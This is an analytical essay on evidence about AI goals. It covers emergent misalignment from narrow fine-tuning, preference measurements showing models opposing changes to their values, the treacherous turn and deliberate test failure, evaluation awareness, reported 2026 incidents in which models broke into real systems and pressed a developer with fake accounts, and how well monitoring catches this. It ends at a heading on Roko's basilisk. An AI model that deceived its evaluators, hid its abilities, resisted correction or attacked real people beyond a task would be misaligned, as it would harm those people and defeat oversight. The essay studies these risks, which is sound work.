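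According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80 per cent of the time afterwards. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0 per cent for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it responded that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba.

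Control experiments show that neither fine-tuning nor insecure code causes the effect by itself. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that training on correct code didn't produce it. Marks and colleagues report that the same kind of training no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if researchers change the requests so that users explicitly ask for insecure code.

The effect does not depend on code either. Wang and colleagues also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money fast, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information, which suggests that the training brought out something already in the network.

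Marks and colleagues think the network already contained characters before fine-tuning, and that each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to the assistant being conscientious and 0.02 to its being malicious. A conscientious programmer slips an unrequested flaw into 1 per cent of answers, and a malicious one into half of them. The malicious programmer is 50 times as likely to produce a flawed answer, so a single one raises the probability of malice to about 0.5. If the user had asked for the flaw, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 0.02. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating, but the idea fits the control experiment, in which users asked for the flaws. It also explains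 why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States had 38 states, apparently because the training had made the assistant more like someone from the nineteenth century.

Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They identified a *feature* (a pattern in the network's internal activity) that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) did something similar in four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

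But as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that the model becomes a generally evil character. They used the network's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how much each question differed from the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, misbehaviour fell as this difference grew, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

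These results show that the change is less consistent than a complete switch of character would be. They don't explain why an answer to an unrelated question would be malicious rather than just wrong. The two accounts may be compatible if, after training, the network assigns the highest probability to the assistant being malicious when the situation resembles those it was trained on.

### Are good and evil characters close together?

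In 2023 Musk worried that an AI taught one trait might flip to the opposite, and Alexander replied that there was little evidence of such flips. The best evidence since then that something like them can happen is emergent misalignment, in which training on a few thousand examples, or strengthening one feature, can make a helpful assistant talk about ruling people.

The fine-tuned model is not an exact mirror image of the helpful assistant, however. Most of its answers to Betley and colleagues' questions remained acceptable. Of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found most effective at producing misalignment, several concerned sarcasm, and different training sets brought out different mixtures of bad behaviour. "Helpful assistant" seems to have several opposites, as "all-good god" does. Li and colleagues also found that the opposites don't lie in a single direction. They took the internal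 direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, that model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

Even if a good character and a bad one are close together, training may reach one more easily than the other. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, clear misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, but with code the bad share had to reach about 75 per cent. Reversing the misalignment looked easier, as 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned model's bad answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

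Comparing 6,000 examples with 120 exaggerates how much harder it is to spoil a model than to repair it, because nobody showed that spoiling one takes all 6,000. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the models' seemingly almost immediate recovery largely reflected the length of the training answers. After the researchers corrected for length, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. If that holds generally, good character has much less of an advantage than Wang and colleagues' figures suggest.

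It may also be hard to confine bad behaviour to one subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned its narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Good training can spread too, as when the health advice repaired a model that had learned bad behaviour from code.

A bad character can be easy to reach through training and still be improbable, because developers are aiming for a good one. But these experiments undermine the assumption that training can fail only by producing goals near the intended ones. A small mistake in the data can sometimes produce hostility, so the probability of a hostile AI should be higher than the examples of tomatoes and keys suggest.

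### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of 23 language models by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model without a real ranking would often choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes showed this pattern.

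The researchers then estimated an average utility *μ* for each outcome and a variance *σ*² for how much that utility fluctuated. On their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

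Some of the preferences were objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models' choices tended to show more opposition to gaining power by force, but also more opposition to changes in their own values.

Consistency alone doesn't favour good goals over bad ones, since reversing every choice would produce an equally consistent ranking. The similarity between models is more informative. Larger models had more similar rankings, whereas if each model's goals were drawn independently at random, two models would be as likely to have opposed rankings as similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the rankings became more alike because the models learned from much of the same text. The similarity is good evidence against treating goals as random, although the shared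 text means the 23 models are far from independent tests.

A later study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026), asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across these tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A figure like ten American lives for one Japanese life may therefore depend heavily on the task the model is doing.

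Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would work harder for what they said they preferred. They fitted preference rankings for seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices. Then they gave each model writing tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

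The models could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced the preferred version 77 per cent of the time. They also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. So some values affect what models do, but a ranking of outcomes is a poor guide to which ones. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites similar results from other researchers, including a study in which models agreed almost perfectly about their values but often didn't act on them.

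### Would a superintelligence have the same origins?

All this evidence comes from models that learned to imitate people before they learned to do much else, and a superintelligence might not learn that way. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without copying human games, so a network can learn to pursue an aim without adopting a human character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunities to do the same, especially in work with no human counterpart, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making their account noticeably less useful. If human text did come to matter less, its decent characters and its villains would both have less influence on an AI's goals, and indifferent goals would become more likely again.

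A superintelligence might also keep learning after its developers finish training it. Suppose that at each major update a good AI has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad, and a bad AI has the same chance of turning good. An AI that starts out good then has a 57 per cent chance of being good after 100 updates, and with more updates the chance approaches 50 per cent, whether the AI started good or bad. If a bad AI instead has a 4 per cent chance of turning good at each update, the long-run chance of a good AI is 80 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues saw was real.

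An AI that could protect its goals might stop this drift and keep whatever goals it had when it first became able to resist. The larger models' stated dislike of changes to their values suggests that it might want to. Developers would have to identify the AI's goals before it could resist, and some current models can already tell when they are being tested, which could make this harder.

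## Is good behaviour evidence if a hostile AI would also behave well?

Developers who can't infer an AI's goals from its training can still watch what it does. They could cut it off from the outside world, put it through many trials, and release it only if it behaved well in all of them. Bostrom objects in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a hostile AI that understood its situation would also behave well until it was too strong for people to stop. He calls the switch from good behaviour to hostile behaviour a *treacherous turn*. An AI that cared only about sand would have the same reason to behave well at first if it expected people to get in its way, so most of the points here about hostile AIs apply to it too.

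### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with the sceptical theists' view that a god could have reasons we can't imagine for allowing suffering. Bostrom says an AI that looks benevolent may not be, because it could have plans we can't detect. Like the sceptical theists, he answers evidence against an important belief by pointing out that the agent is much cleverer than the people judging it.

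Besides behaving well, the hostile AI Bostrom describes might hide its abilities by failing the harder tests on purpose, so that nobody became alarmed. It might even provoke its programmers into deleting it, if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. Inspecting its internal workings might not expose the deception, since it could expect the inspection and adjust its thinking. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides the thought.

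Danaher draws two opposite conclusions about Bostrom's treacherous turn and doesn't choose between them. One is that the idea is absurd. Critics of sceptical theism describe a walker who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree and can't tell whether to untie the child, because the suffering might serve some greater good. The treacherous turn could leave us similarly unsure how to deal with machines. If an AI can pretend to be less capable than it is, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be superintelligent and waiting to act. Danaher compares this to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. People rightly ignore Hume's point in daily life, and perhaps they should ignore Bostrom's too and carry on with cautious testing.

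The other conclusion is that we should worry more than Bostrom does. If a superintelligence could plan in ways we can't imagine, no test would reassure us, and neither would any benefits it gave us, because they might be part of a longer plan. We should then stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn.

Danaher admits several differences between the two cases:

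- God is supposed to have the greatest possible intelligence and power, whereas a superintelligence would only have far more than we do.
- Sceptical theists explain away apparent evil, and Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.
- Belief in God affects nearly everything else a person believes. The treacherous turn affects only what we infer about AIs, so it casts no doubt on oranges or sunrises.
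- God is supposed to have made the whole world, so everything in it is some evidence of what God wants. We see an AI only in the artificial conditions of a test. Danaher thinks this difference supports the second conclusion.

The last difference matters less for current models, which companies release to the public. But no one has yet seen how an AI behaves when people can no longer stop it.

Both conclusions seem too strong. Suspecting Watson was absurd because nobody had reason to think a quiz program could plan a deception, but that reason doesn't apply to a system that can. The comparison with Hume is also loose, since Hume gives no reason why the sun should stop rising, while Bostrom gives the AI a motive for changing its behaviour and says when it would do so. Good behaviour should reassure us less the more likely a hostile AI would be to produce it, and likelihood ratios can express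 this.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a friendly AI has a 0.99 probability of behaving well in a test, and a hostile one has a 0.95 probability because it usually realises that it is being tested. The likelihood ratio for good behaviour is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04 in favour of friendliness. Someone who started with even odds should, after seeing good behaviour, think the AI 51 per cent likely to be friendly. A lapse has a probability of 0.01 from the friendly AI and 0.05 from the hostile one, so it favours hostility by 5 to 1.

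Now suppose the developers find a test that a hostile AI would pass only 30 per cent of the time. The table compares the two tests.

| | Hostile AI passes 95% of the time | Hostile AI passes 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI passes | 1.04 to 1 for friendly | 3.3 to 1 for friendly |
| The AI fails | 5 to 1 for hostile | 70 to 1 for hostile |

Passing the harder test raises the probability that the AI is friendly from 50 to 77 per cent. So good behaviour is evidence of friendliness even though a hostile AI might also behave well, but it is strong evidence only if a hostile AI would often have failed the test.

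Repeating a weak test may add little evidence, because whatever got a hostile AI through one test will probably get it through the next. If the results were independent, passing the first test 100 times would favour friendliness by about 62 to 1. But in an extreme case where 95 per cent of possible hostile AIs recognise and pass every test, and 99 per cent of possible friendly ones also pass every test, the ratio after 100 passes is still 1.04 to 1.

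A perfect test record can count slightly against an AI. Suppose a friendly AI makes an honest mistake in 1 per cent of tests, at random. Half of all hostile AIs never slip, and the other half slip in 10 per cent of tests, so a hostile AI has a 95 per cent chance of passing any one test, compared with 99 per cent for the friendly AI. But the probability of passing 100 in a row is 0.37 for the friendly AI and about 0.5 for the hostile one, which favours hostility by 1.4 to 1. The model is crude, but it shows that we need to know what would make each kind of AI fail, as well as how many tests the AI has passed.

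A hostile AI needs skill as well as a motive to pass most tests. Suppose an observer thinks there is only a 0.2 probability that a hostile AI can hide its aims reliably, and that it would otherwise pass 40 per cent of the time. Its overall probability of passing is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so if a friendly AI would always pass, a pass favours friendliness by about 1.9 to 1. For a superintelligence, the probability that it can hide its aims should be much closer to 1, and the ratio would also fall towards 1.

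### Explaining away bad behaviour

Someone who believes an AI is friendly can reverse Bostrom's argument, much as Law reversed theodicies. When the AI does something terrible, they can say it was playing a part, made a mistake, or knew the test wasn't real. If both sides may always explain away behaviour that counts against them, nothing the AI does will be evidence for either view.

The two sets of explanations aren't equally good, however. A hostile AI has a motive to look friendly, because people release AIs that seem friendly and retrain or delete those that don't. For the same reason, a friendly AI has hardly any motive to look hostile, so its defenders have to explain a bad act as some kind of lapse. That explanation can be plausible when the test is artificial. If such a test makes a friendly AI lapse 4 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and a hostile one still lapses 5 per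 cent of the time, a lapse favours hostility by only 1.25 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

Such an explanation is more than an excuse if it has evidence besides the act it explains and makes predictions that could turn out false. Two groups of incidents from 2026 show the difference.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. So there is independent evidence that the test misled the models. A well-meaning model is more likely to break in if it has been misled, which makes the break-ins weaker evidence about the models' goals. They don't show that the goals were good, because an ill-meaning model might have done the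 same. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

The other case began in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as an exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

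Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. If it attacked only because it believed its victims weren't real, it should not have attacked in those situations. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

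The failure of this excuse doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was hostile. A model that was only trying to finish the exercise might also have attacked people and given a poor justification. But even if the model was only playing a part, that may not be reassuring, because a model playing a villain, as in emergent misalignment, can do real damage if it has real tools.

The same standard applies to explaining away good behaviour. We need some evidence that a particular model can recognise tests and conceal a plan before we suspect it of waiting to make a treacherous turn. There is now plenty of evidence that models can recognise tests.

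### What does suspicion of being tested show?

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. In December 2026 AISI reported on this and other obstacles to monitoring AIs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

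A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and neither the thought nor the conclusion has to change what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure the effect on choices more directly. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity went through records of its behaviour in audits, and a second model scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

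cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, in either direction or size. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5's reasoning about simulated victims would fit the second pattern if it were sincere.

An AI's suspicion that it is being tested tells us very little about its motives. When a company's security department sends staff a fake scam email, an honest employee and a crooked one may both recognise it, because that takes attention and experience, which either can have. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave as it otherwise would. If a friendly AI would suspect a test in 96 per cent of runs and a hostile one in 98 per cent, suspicion multiplies the odds that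 an AI is hostile by only about 1.02.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that an AI is friendly the more often a hostile AI would suspect the test. Suppose a hostile AI behaves well 99 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects half of all tests, it behaves well in 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 64.5 per cent of all tests. A friendly AI that behaves well 99 per cent of the time is then about 1.5 times as likely to behave well in a test. If the hostile AI suspects 96 per cent of tests, it behaves well in 96.2 per cent of all tests, and the ratio drops to 1.03.

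Evaluators have already had to discount good results for this reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model so often said it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think it had learned much, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

A model can also behave better in tests without having any secret plan. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the measures companies use. Such a model might have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests, without learning to be as careful elsewhere. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a more strategic possibility, that a model seems more cooperative because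 it infers that its release depends on looking safe. Either kind of model would behave better in tests than in use, so finding that gap wouldn't tell us which kind we had.

### Arguing from what nobody has seen

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). But cheema notes that Anthropic's investigations had found Mythos 5.2 more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness affects how confident it can be that a model is safe.

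XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about why newer models behaved better, though both had found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic might have trained the newer models better, or the models might have been better at noticing tests. Both explanations predict the improvement, so it doesn't help us choose between them. But better training should also improve a model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, whereas being better at noticing tests should not.

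Anthropic set out its general reasoning in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, most of the report's other claims rest on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have noticed a badly misaligned model, so not having seen one is good evidence that there isn't one.

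This reasoning is valid, and in the earlier example it amounts to claiming that a hostile AI would pass 30 per cent of the time instead of 95. Its conclusion therefore depends on whether the claim about covert capabilities is true. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that evaluation awareness might be more common. AISI's December findings make both worries more serious.

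Part of Anthropic's case also depends on how independent the chances of catching each harmful attempt are. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to attempt something harmful several times, that monitors could see many of these attempts, and that they would probably catch at least one. If monitors had a 30 per cent chance of catching each of ten attempts, and the chances were independent, they would catch at least one 97 per cent of the time. If whatever hid the first attempt also hid the other nine, the chance would stay at 30 per cent.

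The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

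METR's main reason for reassurance is the models' limited capability. A model too weak to carry out a hostile plan is safe for now whatever it wants, so its weakness isn't evidence that its goals are friendly rather than hostile. This reassurance will shrink as models improve, and it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence.

### What could tell the two hypotheses apart?

To distinguish a friendly AI from a hostile one, we need evidence that a hostile one couldn't easily fake. More realistic tests are one source. AISI has built a tool that simulates the conditions in which people use models, which makes it harder for models to detect that they are being tested. If a hostile model can't tell a test from real use, it will fail more often, so a pass will be stronger evidence that a model is friendly. This works only as long as people can build tests that the model doesn't recognise.

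Evidence from inside the network may stay useful for longer than evidence from behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has done so. Evaluators could then look for signs of deception as well as signs that the model suspects a test. But a sign of deception is useful only if it is much more common in deceptive models than in honest ones. Evaluators have to check this on models whose aims they already know.

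According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic deliberately trained some models to be thoroughly misaligned and found that their bad behaviour wasn't subtle. This is valuable because it measures how often a hostile model would pass as well behaved, which we would otherwise have to guess. The post's author still considers it a weak argument, and a model made hostile on purpose may well be clumsier than one that became hostile by itself and learned to hide it.

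Records of an AI's training, and of how earlier versions behaved, can also help to distinguish the hypotheses when its present behaviour doesn't. A hostile AI may control what it does in today's test, but it didn't choose the text and rewards that first shaped it, and it couldn't have hidden anything before it was able to deceive people. Anthropic relies partly on such evidence when it argues that its new models probably resemble older ones trained in similar ways, though it also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

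A realistic test, an internal measurement and a training record are more useful together if they don't all fail for the same reason. Three independent results that each favoured friendliness by 3.3 to 1 would together favour it by about 36 to 1. These three sources are closer to independent than three versions of one test, since a model that recognised the test might still be unable to disguise its internal activity. A superintelligence might be able to do both, and most of the evidence would then have to come from the training record.

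## Do opposite hypotheses cancel when we decide what to do?

Companies and governments have to decide what to build, fund, delay or forbid before the evidence about a superintelligence's goals is complete. For any reason to take an action, someone can describe a hypothesis under which the same action does harm. Whether the reasons for and against cancel depends on simple arithmetic.

Suppose an act is worth +*V* if one hypothesis is true, −*V* if its mirror is true, and nothing otherwise. If the hypotheses have probabilities *p* and *q*, the act's expected value is

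*pV* − *qV* = (*p* − *q*)*V*.

The expected value is zero only if *p* equals *q*. If *p* is 0.0010, *q* is 0.0009 and *V* is 1,000,000, it is 100. Someone who rounded both probabilities to 0.001 would wrongly conclude that neither option was better. The larger *V* is, the closer *p* and *q* must be before we can ignore the difference.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God even if they can't tell whether he exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes a bet in which a believer risks something finite and gains infinite happiness if God exists. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so believing has the higher expected value however unlikely God is to exist.

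Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way as Pascal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*. This is the *many-gods objection*. One god might reward Christians and punish Muslims for ever, while another might do the reverse. Philosophers have also invented gods to mirror Pascal's. The "Professor's God" rewards people who stay sceptical for lack of evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. Michael Martin's "perverse master" punishes anyone who bets on him, and is mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*.

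Pascal can't reply that some gods are more probable than others, because 0.0010 times infinity is no larger than 0.0009 times infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Infinite rewards cause problems even without rival gods. Someone who brushes their teeth might go to heaven, and so might someone who doesn't, so both acts have infinite expected value and there seems to be no reason to brush.

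Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, think this technical fault can be repaired. They imagine two equally happy heavens, one that we would reach with probability 0.000001 and another with probability 0.999999. Anyone would choose the second, although both rewards are infinite. They propose comparing the happiness each option provides period by period. If the two gods in the first calculation gave one unit of happiness or misery a day, the expected balance after *n* days would be 0.0001 × *n*, which keeps growing. The many-gods objection then works only if the probabilities are equal.

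Duncan replaces the infinite reward with a huge finite one, which also makes the probabilities matter, but thinks the objection still succeeds. A god who favours sceptics is improbable, but so is a god who saves only believers, because that would be morally strange. Duncan concludes that we can't say the traditional god is more likely. But it doesn't follow that we know the two probabilities are equal. If each could reasonably be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and *V* is a million, the expected value could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000.

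### A mugger without a gun

Finite rewards also cause a problem. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises. The promise therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

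In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that other people in the alley might have magical powers too, and might reward Pascal for refusing to pay. The mugger tricks him by mentioning only the reward for paying. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can ignore a remote possibility if an equally probable and equally valuable one favors the opposite choice, but not just because it is remote. If he fears that the mugger will knock him out, for example, he should step back, because no matching possibility makes standing still equally safe.

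This justifies keeping the wallet only if the two probabilities match very closely. Suppose the promised reward is 10¹⁸ days and its probability is 10⁻¹⁶. If the probability of an equal reward for refusing is 2 per cent lower, paying still has an expected advantage of 2 days, which is more than the wallet is worth. If the mugger raises his offer to 10³⁰ days and the probabilities stay the same, they have to match to within one part in 10¹⁴, and minute differences between them outweigh everything Pascal ordinarily cares about.

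Hiller and Hasan point out that the mugger's own behaviour counts against him, since someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet. A reward for refusing may therefore be more likely than a reward for handing the wallet over. But by the same arithmetic, Pascal should go looking for muggers to refuse. He could instead assign probabilities that fall faster than the promises grow, but in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue he admits that he has no independent reason to do so. He could also reject an assumption that Bostrom builds into the story, that 2,000 happy days are always twice as good as 1,000. If the value of extra days levels off, larger promises eventually stop making a difference.

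In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) replaces the mugger's magic with the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. Carlsmith estimated a 25 per cent chance that a certain sort of advanced AI would scheme. That is far above 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is a reason not to dismiss worries about AI as a mugging of this kind. One person may still have only a tiny chance of helping, and whether they have an equal chance of doing harm depends on what they do.

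### Lenman and the old lady

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of our actions. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), he reasons that actions that affect who will be born have enormous effects that nobody can trace. Many important actions do this directly, and many trivial ones contribute to it, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concludes that a moral theory based on consequences can't guide us, much as critics say that sceptical theism leaves people unable to decide whether to prevent suffering. The online essay *consequentialism and cluelessness* objects that what matters is a separate question from whether we can keep track of it.

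Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. The delay can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so who is born and everything that person does. These effects persist, and they don't balance out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the average size of the total would be about 80 units. But since the total is as likely to be bad as good, its *expected* value is zero.

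Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an exactly matching story in which not helping her leads to one. Treating the two as equally likely requires some form of the principle of indifference, which Lenman rejects. Greaves replies that some restricted form of the principle must be right, even if nobody can yet state it, because medical statistics already relies on similar reasoning.

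In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to think that one act would tend to have better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think that its alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for bednets, which prevent young children from dying of malaria. Saving children also affects population size. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few, but the two arguments are not symmetrical. No plausible principle makes a claim and its denial equally probable just because the arguments are inconclusive.

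*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Some cases may well be hard to classify, but the dictator stories, unlike the arguments about population, match in every detail.

### Which kind of ignorance do we have about AI?

Some of our ignorance about superintelligence is simple. A programmer's coffee break might set off a chain of accidents that ends in a friendly AI or a hostile one, but each such story has an exact counterpart in which the programmer stays at the desk. These possibilities cancel, so they give the programmer no reason to take the break or skip it.

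Whether a superintelligence would care about people is more like the question about bednets. Companies try to build AIs that customers like, which is a reason to expect that it would. But an AI can also earn rewards by only seeming friendly, so there is reason to doubt it too. Because these reasons aren't mirror images of each other, anyone who says they cancel needs to argue that they balance exactly.

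Many practical decisions are like this. Suppose a researcher discovers a cheap way to make AIs follow instructions more reliably. Publishing it could help developers build a friendly superintelligence. But it could also make AIs more profitable, leading companies to build stronger ones before anyone knows how to check them, and it could help someone use an AI to hurt people. The researcher has reasons for and against publishing, and no agreed way to compare them.

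### Deciding with a range of credences

Greaves suggests that complex cluelessness may call for imprecise credences, and she considers three rules for acting on them. The laboratory that must decide whether to switch on its superintelligence shows how the rules differ. Suppose the staff's credence that the superintelligence would preserve humanity ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. If a preserver is worth +100 and a destroyer −100, the expected value of switching it on is between −20 and +40. If a destroyer is worth −300, the expected value is between −140 and −20.

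| Rule | Loss of 100 | Loss of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Liberal*: an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every credence in the range | Both acts are permissible | Only leaving it off is permissible |
| *Restrictive*: an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any credence in the range | Neither act is permissible | Only leaving it off is permissible |
| *Supervaluational*: an act is definitely permissible or impermissible only if every credence in the range agrees | There is no definite answer | Only leaving it off is permissible |

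With the larger loss, the staff can reach a firm decision without settling whether the machine is more likely to preserve humanity or destroy it, but with equal stakes they would have to settle that first.

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, the staff would be like Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options, but most people in that position would happily pick either. If two options are exactly equal, an extra unit of value for one of them settles the choice. But if the staff got an extra unit for switching the machine on, the range would run from −19 to +41 and they would be as stuck as before, so their reasons haven't cancelled.

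Greaves also points out that people face much the same uncertainty when they choose careers or decide whether to have children, and most of them still manage to decide. The staff may simply have to use their judgement.

### Roko's basilisk

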